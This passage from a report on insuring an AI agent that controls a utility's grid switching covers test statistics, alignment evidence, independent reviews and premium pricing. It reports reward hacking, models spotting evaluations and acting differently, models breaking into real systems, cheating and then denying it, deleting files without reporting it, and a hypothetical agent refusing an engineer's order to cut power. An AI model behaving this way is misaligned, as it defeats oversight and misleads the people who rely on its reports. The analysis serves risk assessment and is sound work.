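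### How a clean result can mislead

**Unrepresentative tests.** A test without failures puts a limit on the failure rate in real use only if the test resembles that use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Kaur had no comparable data on real attacks, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from those.

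A random sample can also include too few of the situations that matter most. If 5% of Lindal's orders come during storms, only about 150 of the 3,000 situations will involve storms. With no failures in those 150, the upper bound on the failure rate for storm orders is 1 in 50. The insurer should ask for tests on several thousand more storm situations, with their results reported separately.

**Repeated scenarios.** Testers could reach 30,000 clean runs by repeating 300 situations 100 times each. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out, so they are not independent. Kaur gives a standard correction:

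effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per situation, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 594 independent runs, and the upper bound on dangerous orders rises from five a year to about 250. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a fuller statistical model when repetition matters.

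The same problem affects red teaming. If an expert sends the agent 100 messages and adapts each to the previous reply, the messages count as a single trial.

**Mistakes in marking.** Software usually has to judge thousands of results, and it can miss failures. If Lindal's checking software catches only 80% of dangerous orders, the upper bound after 3,000 apparently clean runs is about 63 dangerous orders a year instead of 50. Testers can measure the software's catch rate by planting orders they know are dangerous.

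Pan and colleagues propose repeating the affected tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow. A short retest may not show whether the new version is good enough, so *AgentAssay* (2026) allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In its example, the verdict after 50 runs is inconclusive because the agent's true success rate could still be as low as 79%, below the required 85%. An operator in a hurry might treat an inconclusive result as a pass unless the insurance policy forbids it.

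Operators can hide failures by choosing the tests or the tester. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If Lindal hired ten testers to do 3,000 runs each and sent the insurer only the best report, that report would have a 40% chance of showing no failures. Insurers that accept such reports will attract the operators with the most failures to hide.

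Kaur recommends that evaluators publish their plan and decision rules before they start, and that independent bodies keep some test problems secret. Lindal could still pay for its own testing, but the insurer could choose the tester, select the test situations from Lindal's records and require a report on every run. Lindal's safety case, which cites 60,000 clean orders, deserves less weight because Lindal ran those tests itself. Even an independent tester can get a misleading result if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

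### How well tests predict failures in use

OpenAI has published some of the best recent evidence on this question. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write its own. They used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then checked the forecasts after its release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

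When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, these simulations correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, covers only banned content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts only 54%, which is close to chance. This supports using ordinary situations to estimate how often a system fails, and reserving deliberately difficult ones for finding out how badly it can fail.

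The forecast rates were less accurate. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, although they did better for behaviours that had changed substantially.

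Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. In a separate experiment with coding agents, they reduced such differences by giving the simulator the original files and records of past tool responses. An AI judge comparing a real run with a simulated one then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this material. Forecasts based on older public conversations were less accurate than those based on recent private ones, so an insurer should use Lindal's own records where it can.

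In June 2026 OpenAI said it had begun using the method alongside its other safety checks (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026)). The evidence mainly concerns chatbot replies, so forecasts for switching orders could be more or less accurate. The method also has the usual difficulty with rare events, because a million simulated conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million.

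More capable models are not necessarily much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and had them attempt each task five times. Over that period, reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on general research tasks, even though the models had become much more capable. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five attempts. However, newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was a better guide to how often they succeeded.

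The study covered only 191 tasks, and developers have since released stronger models than the ones it tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that an upgrade makes Lindal's agent safer. It should also check whether the agent's failures are predictable, not just its average score. Two agents might each handle 90% of situations correctly. If one always fails on the same 10%, Lindal can send those situations to an engineer, but if the other fails unpredictably, Lindal cannot tell which orders need checking.

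### A one-page test summary

An underwriter needs the results in a form that shows what the testers examined and what they left out. Kaur proposes a detailed reporting template for red-team results. A shorter version for Lindal's agent, covering all four kinds of test, might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 4.2, with the language model, permissions and interlock now in use |
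| Tester | An engineering firm chosen by the insurer and paid by Lindal. It agreed the plan in advance and reported every run |
| What counts as a failure | Any order likely to hurt someone if it reached the equipment |
| Pass mark | No more than one such order reaching the equipment in ten years |
| Benchmark | 97% of 400 standard problems solved. Not used to estimate losses |
| Performance evaluation | No failures in 3,000 situations from separate incidents. Upper bound: 50 dangerous orders a year before the interlock |
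| Storms | No failures in 150 situations. Upper bound: 1 in 50 storm orders |
| Marking | The checking software caught all 100 dangerous orders that the testers planted |
| Interlock | Misses one dangerous order in 500, according to Lindal. This would meet the pass mark if the interlock and the agent failed independently |
| Fault injection | 400 runs with a false sensor reading. The agent gave 12 dangerous orders, and the interlock let three through. Estimate: 0.4 a year reaching the equipment, with an upper bound of about one a year |
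| Red teaming | Three separate attempts. All three teams found a weakness planted in a copy of the agent. Worst result on the real agent: 60,000 homes cut off |
| Not tested | Current from rooftop solar panels, and a storm lasting more than two days |
| When to retest | After any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or interlock |
| Verdict | Fail. Lindal should give the interlock its own sensor and limit total disconnections over several hours, then repeat the affected tests |

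## Judging whether the system is aligned

Suppose Lindal gives its interlock a separate sensor, limits total disconnections and passes the repeated tests. The insurer can use the results to estimate claims only if the agent behaves the same way in service as it did in the simulator. A worn circuit breaker fails at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI agent can sometimes recognise a test and act differently. If the agent behaved well only when it suspected a test, the insurer could learn little about how it would behave on the live network, even from 1.5 million clean runs in a simulator.

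The insurer therefore needs separate evidence about the agent's alignment, meaning how far it pursues what its developer and operator intend, including when nobody is watching.

### Mistakes, gaming and different aims

An engineer tells Lindal's agent to isolate the line at Mill Lane, and it isolates the wrong line because two villages have a Mill Lane. The agent misunderstood the instruction and would probably make the same mistake in a simulator, so ordinary tests can measure how often this happens.

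Reward hacking, in which an agent games its target, is harder to catch. Suppose Lindal scores the agent on how long customers are without power, and the clock stops when the agent closes the fault record. The agent then improves its score by closing records before the power is back. Testers will miss this if they rely on the same score as Lindal, so they should check whether the simulated homes have electricity.

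An agent might also pursue a different aim. Suppose Lindal's agent has learned in training to put uninterrupted power above the instructions of Lindal's staff. An engineer orders it to cut the power to a line that has fallen near a school, and it keeps the line live. If it disobeyed only when it judged that the power supply was real, no simulator would reveal the problem. This example is speculative, and most published incidents come from software work and cybersecurity tests rather than power grids.

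The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly distinguishes between mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Under the duty drafted for Lindal, the insurer would have to pay for all three, but the distinction affects how far it can trust a test that finds no problems.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes how they tested it. Some also publish risk reports. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as very low. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second full risk report.

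Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's checks without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one. If the models cannot hide serious misbehaviour, Anthropic's failure to find any is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

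Anthropic gave the rating "low" when assessing catastrophes, such as a model tampering with AI safety research or escaping the company's control, so an insurer should not read it as a rating of Lindal's agent. Anthropic judged these catastrophes less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own use. A €27 million fire is far too small to count as one, but Lindal's insurer would have to pay for it.

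These documents also go out of date quickly. The August report mainly covers models that Anthropic had in mid-July. By 1 September there was a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card included a section by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, though an underwriter might mistake the section for an independent check on alignment. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

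### What an outside review found

METR did examine alignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

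METR's main reason for reassurance, that models have limited capabilities, does not carry over to a power grid. A model would need considerable skill to cause a catastrophe from inside a well-defended AI company, but very little to black out a town if Lindal has already given it control of the switches. The insurer also cannot assume that limited capabilities will still be a safeguard when the policy comes up for renewal.

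Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models or study any customer's system.

### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in pre-release tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes it much harder to treat good behaviour in a test as representative of behaviour in use, although a model that considers this possibility may still behave the same way in both.

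If the same rate applied to Lindal's 3,000 clean runs, only 120 of them would show how the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 1,000 if all 3,000 runs counted.

That calculation is pessimistic, because the agent might suspect a test just as often on the live network, in which case the simulator would be a fair sample. The testers can check this by comparing how often the agent's written reasoning mentions being tested in the simulator and in Lindal's live logs. Similar rates would be reassuring, but 96% in one and 2% in the other would not. The comparison works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and the Institute finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

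Mistaking a real system for a test is dangerous too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines incidents in which evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but the models were on the open internet and got into real companies' systems. An agent that thought Lindal's live network was an exercise might take risks that it would avoid if it knew that real customers could be affected.

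A clean alignment assessment is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise that they are being tested. Suppose an insurer starts with a 1 in 20 chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the assessment would catch nine in ten such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1 in 190. If models with the fault usually recognise the assessment and behave well, so that it catches only two in ten, the chance falls only to about 1 in 25. Nobody yet knows which catch rate is closer to the truth for the leading models.

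### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that lets an insurer compare models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios are private, which keeps them out of the models' training data. Results for seven of the models show how much they differ:

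| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent that cleared a backlog of faults the same way could cut off a customer who needed the line.

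Google's three results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an insurer needs to know the exact model and not just who made it. Small differences matter much less, since the gap between the two OpenAI models would disappear if the cheating rate in a single scenario changed by 7.5 percentage points. An insurer should also ask for results by scenario, because an average can hide the result that matters. A model that cheated one time in five in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, and that low average would be misleading if the one scenario resembled switching.

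The tracker measures models in Gray Swan's scenarios, but Lindal's agent has different instructions, tools and permissions, and may also work alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

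Those experiments used tasks with automatic checks that the agents could see, so the rates could be very different for switching orders. But if Lindal ran ten agents that shared a record of their work, its insurer should want tests of all ten together.

It is less clear whether cheating on small tasks predicts serious harm. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. In research that Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, which supports this view. An insurer can reasonably treat a high cheating rate as a warning, but a low rate is weaker evidence, since a model could be honest about small tasks and still have a dangerous fault that none of the scenarios triggers.

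The insurer also cannot find out whether the agent is aligned by asking it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. If Lindal's agent says that a line is clear or a job is finished, Lindal needs a sensor or a person to confirm it.

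### Records of real incidents

Evidence from incidents in real use avoids the problem of test awareness, but someone has to find the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. An operator's statement that it knows of no incidents is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, since even a company that holds all the logs can miss one.

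Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem is relevant to Lindal, which gives its agent a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described both problems, so an underwriter has good reason to read the faults listed in a system card as well as the overall rating.

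Users report many smaller incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, with some reports in more than one category. It rated 121 reports as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an insurer cannot calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often people used the agents. The collection is more useful as a source of situations to test. For example, an underwriter could check which of the destructive actions have an equivalent on a power grid.

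### Who did the assessing, and what they could publish

An assessor's conclusions are worth more if the company could not have changed or suppressed them. The terms have varied a lot within a few months:

| Assessment in 2026 | What the assessors could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information that Anthropic supplied, plus ten business days of access to the model | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
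| METR's misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| METR's review of automated AI research, November | The internal report and extensive other private data | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |
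| Embedded assessors at OpenAI, announced in November | What each assessor's agreed scope allows | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the terms for the company's assessors, which are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

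Deeper access can change what an assessor is able to say. METR's high-access *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That review concerned a different danger from the October one, so comparing the two does not show how much the extra access contributed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

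Critics doubt that these arrangements are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI labs. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and Anthropic's lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic likens the embedded team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and those regulators can give the banks orders, while METR can only publish.

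Evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says their expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The embedded teams are the best source of evidence about a model that an insurer is likely to get, because no insurer could negotiate similar access for one grid company's policy. However, the teams work on the developer's risks and on their own schedule. They will not examine how Lindal has set up its agent, and they lose no money if Lindal's insurer relies on a mistaken finding of theirs.

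### Five questions for the insurer

An underwriter can turn this evidence into a short procedure. Suppose Lindal's agent runs on the third release of a language model.

1. **Which model and version does the evidence concern?** The published alignment tests used the second release. The insurer should ask the developer what changed, and count the tests as evidence about a similar model only.
2. **Who assessed it?** The developer's own staff ran the tests, and a nonprofit then read their report. That is one set of tests and one opinion on it, not two independent sets of tests.
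3. **Could the assessors publish freely?** The developer could veto the nonprofit's review, but the nonprofit says it removed nothing. The insurer should give the review some weight, and ask whether the developer has ever stopped a review from appearing.
4. **Which behaviours matter for this use?** For switching, the insurer needs to know whether the agent stays within its permissions, reports its work truthfully and stops when an engineer tells it to. Scores for flattering users or refusing to help with chemical weapons matter much less.
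5. **How much harm could the agent do if the evidence is wrong?** The insurer should assume that the agent misuses every switch its account can reach, then work out the cost.

The published evidence will rarely cover all the behaviours in the fourth question, so the insurer should pay for some tests of its own. Testers could write 25 switching problems that each offer a tempting shortcut, such as closing a fault record early, and count how often the agent takes the shortcut. They should test the complete agent, with Lindal's instructions and tools.

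The more harm the agent could do, the stronger the evidence of alignment has to be. If the agent can only disconnect a few farms, the developer's system card and a low cheating rate may be enough. If it could black out a city, no developer or assessor has yet published evidence that would justify relying on the model's alignment alone.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

An insurer that cannot judge the agent's aims can still limit the damage the agent could do. Suppose the insurer does not know whether the agent has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the worst accident it could. Lindal's policy pays up to €100 million.

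| Worst accident within the agent's reach | Expected claims at 1 in 100 | Expected claims at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €1 million a year | €10,000 a year |
| €5 million | €50,000 a year | €500 a year |

The insurer knows equally little about the agent in both rows, but in the second row a wrong guess costs it at most €49,500 a year instead of €990,000. The limits do not have to be perfect. If they failed in one case in 100 and let the agent cause the €100 million accident, the higher figure in the second row would rise only to about €60,000.

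Reach is also much easier to check. If Lindal has 4,000 remotely controlled switches and the agent may use 900 of them, testers can log in with the agent's account on a copy of the control system and try the other 3,100. They can test every one of those switches, whereas there is no complete list of what a language model might do. The result also doesn't depend on the agent's aims, provided the limits are enforced by equipment that the agent cannot change.

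The insurer still has to check the real connections, not just the plan. The models in Anthropic's incidents reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be closed. Lindal could make the same kind of mistake during maintenance.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes the broader objection that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models' capabilities. After agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, AI companies hurried to contain them, but limits can make people complacent about what happens inside them. An agent restricted to 900 rural switches could still injure a repair crew, or mislead an engineer into giving a bad order to one of the other 3,100.

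Limits also make the agent less useful. If it can restore only 20,000 homes before it has to wait for an engineer, then when a storm cuts off 200,000, many of them will be without power for longer. Lindal will press for wider permissions, and the insurer will have to go back to the evidence about alignment to decide whether to agree.

### Whether insurers can judge alignment at all

Weil believes insurers can judge alignment well enough for this purpose, because they need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, not the exact chance of a disaster. They would charge more when they have little evidence, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity and misalignment. A developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders examine its models.

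Insurers have some evidence about whether a model is aligned. Trout and colleagues report sustained improvement on published tests of whether models are helpful, harmless and honest. An insurer can also rank models without knowing the absolute risk of any of them. For example, it can prefer an agent built on a model that cheats in 1% of runs to one built on a model that cheats in half of them, without needing a theory of alignment.

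The case against having insurers judge alignment is that even the best-placed experts cannot do it. The AI Security Institute says that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot guarantee how their systems will behave. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even after reading Anthropic's private report. An insurer with less access and fewer specialists would probably do worse.

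Weil's tax also works less well when the operator pays it. Lindal cannot make the model company more open. It can only pay the surcharge, switch to another model or go without the agent, and it has little choice because three companies supply most of the market. The tax would affect the developer only if many operators switched models because of it. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance will not cover extreme cases, such as humans losing control of AI systems.

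The sceptics are right that an insurer cannot certify a model as aligned. It does not have to if it writes the policy so that it could still pay the claims if an agent with a clean record turned out to be misaligned. It can use the evidence to turn down the worst models and to decide when to widen an agent's permissions.

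## Setting the premium and limiting correlated losses

Once the insurer has examined Lindal and tested its agent, it has to turn the results into a price. Insurers usually price from past claims, but AI agents have produced few so far, and an operator may have replaced its agent by the time the insurer settles a claim. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that relies on test results until better records exist:

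premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − margin)

### A price for Lindal

The figures in this table are invented, except for the number of orders, which comes from Lindal's logs.

| Term | What it measures | Lindal's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The average cost of an accident | €8 million |
| Probability | How often a use of the system causes an accident | 1 dangerous order in 10,000, of which 1 in 50 harms customers |
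| Exposure | How much the operator uses the system | 50,000 orders a year |
| System | Safety features that the tests did not measure | 0.8, because engineers can take over quickly |
| Sector | How risky the operator's line of business is | 1.5, because people depend on electricity |
| Accumulation | The chance that one cause leads to claims from many customers | 1.3, because other utilities use the same model |
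| Margin | The share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit | 10% |

Lindal says its interlock misses one dangerous order in 500. The insurer assumes it misses one in 50, in case the agent and the interlock can still fail together.

On these figures, the agent gives five dangerous orders a year and causes an accident about once in ten years. At €8 million each, accidents cost an average of €800,000 a year. The three factors multiply to 1.56, which raises this to about €1.25 million. Dividing by 0.9 adds the margin and gives a premium of about €1.39 million.

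If the agent gave one dangerous order in 1,000, the premium would be about €13.9 million. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean test runs can't rule out that rate, but 30,000 clean runs rule out any rate above one in 10,000. If the insurer charges for the highest rate that the tests haven't ruled out, the extra 27,000 clean runs could save Lindal up to €12.5 million a year.

Lindal can save this money only if its agent is reliable. An agent that gave a dangerous order in one of every 1,000 runs would give about 30 in 30,000 runs. Offering a lower premium for more testing therefore helps the insurer tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, which reduces adverse selection. But if the developer replaces the model every three months, Lindal will have to pay for the tests four times a year.

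### Where the estimates are weak

Trout and colleagues would estimate the severity of losses from red teaming and past incidents, including similar accidents that did not involve AI. Past AI losses are a poor guide to the average because they vary so widely. CSIS notes that false content from AI systems has cost as little as C$812, in a case involving an Air Canada chatbot, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

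Rare, expensive accidents can account for most of an insurer's expected claims. Suppose 19 of Lindal's accidents in 20 cost €3 million and the other costs €100 million, the most its policy pays. The average is about €8 million, but nearly two-thirds of the expected claims come from an accident that happens once in 200 years. If the €100 million accident actually made up one in ten, the average would be €12.7 million, and an insurer that had assumed one in 20 could go decades without discovering its mistake.

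Exposure is easier to measure. Insurers often base it on a company's size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues would base it on how much the company uses AI. If Lindal doubled its orders to 100,000, its expected claims would double even if its revenue stayed the same. The lead author's company estimates that frontier AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but an insurer that charged by revenue could still have faced more claims for the same premium. Trout and colleagues consider these data too noisy to support strong conclusions.

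Trout and colleagues offer no values for the system and sector factors, so an underwriter has to estimate them and can easily count the same thing twice. If the €8 million came from accidents at other electricity companies, it already reflects the sector's dangers, and the factor of 1.5 should be closer to 1. A discount for the interlock would also be a mistake, because the probability already accounts for it.

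Xu and colleagues propose setting premiums using detailed records of what an agent does for each customer. In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, the average pricing error was $569 per task with this approach, compared with $17,700 when every user of a product paid the same price. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial companies received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The researchers generated the losses with their own rules, so real claims would probably be much harder to predict.

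### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for expenses. If brokers' commissions, testing and claims handling took 25% of the premium, Lindal's price would rise from €1.39 million to €1.92 million.

It also has no term for the cost of capital. An insurer has to hold enough money to pay a large claim, and its shareholders expect a return on that money. If the insurer holds €20 million against Lindal's policy and its shareholders want 10% a year, they would need €2 million a year, but the margin provides only about €139,000.

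A fixed margin fails because two risks with the same average loss can require very different amounts of capital. A 10% yearly chance of losing €8 million and a 1% chance of losing €80 million both cost €800,000 a year on average, so the formula gives them the same price. Xu and colleagues use a formula that separates them:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claims + λ × average claims in the worst 5% of cases

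Here θ is a general loading and λ is the price of bearing extreme losses. In the worst 5% of years, the first risk costs an average of €8 million and the second €16 million. If λ is 0.1, the second premium is €800,000 higher.

Their method also accounts for the policy's terms, which the first formula leaves out. If Lindal pays the first €1 million of each accident and 10% of the rest, an €8 million accident costs the insurer €6.3 million, and Lindal's premium falls from €1.39 million to about €1.09 million.

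### The surcharge for ambiguity

After 3,000 clean runs, someone who began with no idea of the failure rate would estimate it at about one in 3,000. At that rate, Lindal's premium would be €4.6 million. An insurer that prices for a rate of one in 1,000 charges €13.9 million, so its uncertainty about the failure rate adds €9.2 million to Lindal's premium.

Some surcharge is reasonable. If five insurers bid for Lindal's business, the lowest bid is likely to come from the one that has most underestimated the risk, and cautious insurers raise their prices to allow for this. But a large surcharge does more harm when insurance is compulsory, because Lindal cannot respond by running the agent uninsured.

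Catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to bear the cost of rare disasters, give some idea of how large the surcharge might be. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an essay by Reti and Weil, reports that investors have historically wanted the expected loss plus roughly two to five times that amount. For AI disasters, the essay assumes they would want an extra four to six times. If Lindal's insurer applied the AI range to its €800,000 of expected claims, it would charge between €4 million and €5.6 million. That is probably too much for ordinary accidents, because the bonds cover much rarer events. The AI range is also an assumption, not a price anyone has paid.

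### Discounts for safeguards

As with Calder's sensors, a discount works only if it is worth more than the safeguard costs. Suppose a second safety device would cost €500,000 a year and halve the share of dangerous orders that harm customers. If the insurer lowered the premium to reflect the whole reduction in risk, Lindal would save €690,000 a year and should install the device. With a 25% discount, Lindal would save only €350,000 a year and would be better off without it. According to Trout and colleagues, 25% is about the most that cyber insurers offer for excellent security.

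They also want larger discounts for defences that are harder to defeat. A program that reduces customers' messages to a location and a fault code deserves a larger discount than a filter that looks for suspicious messages, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through the filter.

The best precedent they describe comes from American anaesthetists. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the discounts cannot account for the whole fall. The insurers could also learn from many similar operations, whereas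 accidents caused by grid controllers are rare.

Accurate prices prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Xu and colleagues also examined records of 1,000 real coding tasks and estimated that average losses in the worst 5% of cases would fall by 72% if the insurer required a review of the riskiest actions before the agent took them. Correct pricing without the reviews only moved the losses to the insurer.

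### Deductibles that keep the operator careful

A deductible gives Lindal a reason to prevent accidents, but little reason to limit the damage once losses exceed the deductible. Suppose a bad switching order causes a blackout that will cost €30 million, and Lindal could reduce this to €25 million by spending €200,000 on emergency crews. With a €1 million deductible, Lindal pays €1 million of the loss whether or not it calls the crews. If it also had to pay 10% of the loss above the deductible, calling them would reduce its share by €500,000, which is more than the crews cost.

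The insurer should not make Lindal's share larger than Lindal can afford. Under the duty drafted earlier, the insurer pays victims in full up to the limit and then collects Lindal's share, so it loses money if Lindal goes bankrupt. A 10% share of a €100 million accident is €10 million, and Lindal can afford to lose €60 million. A small water company might need a lower percentage or a cap. AI operators have made too few claims for anyone to know how large a deductible must be to change their behaviour.

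### Losses that strike many policies at once

So far, the price depends mostly on Lindal's own accidents. An insurer that covers many utilities also faces accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Trout and colleagues put the losses in the United States at tens of billions of dollars. A study they cite estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies. Businesses probably bore most of the cost themselves, because cyber insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Even companies that have it recover an average of 28% of what a breach costs them.

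A faulty AI model could spread harm in a similar way. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80% of the market. The estimate covers businesses that connect their own software to an AI company's model, so the three companies' share among power companies could be quite different. Three cloud companies also provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on.

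Even a developer's deliberate changes to a model can cause problems. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. A court ruling could also raise the cost of claims against every operator at once, whichever model they use. Trout and colleagues add that agents from different companies could trigger harmful reactions in one another, as automated traders have done in stock market crashes. They estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

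None of these problems has yet caused a major insured loss, and the paper describes the current accumulation risk as low or manageable. Developers can often fix faults quickly, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another model provider. A backup helps if a model stops working, but not if the model has already sent 40 utilities instructions to reconnect fallen lines.

### Why a larger pool does not help

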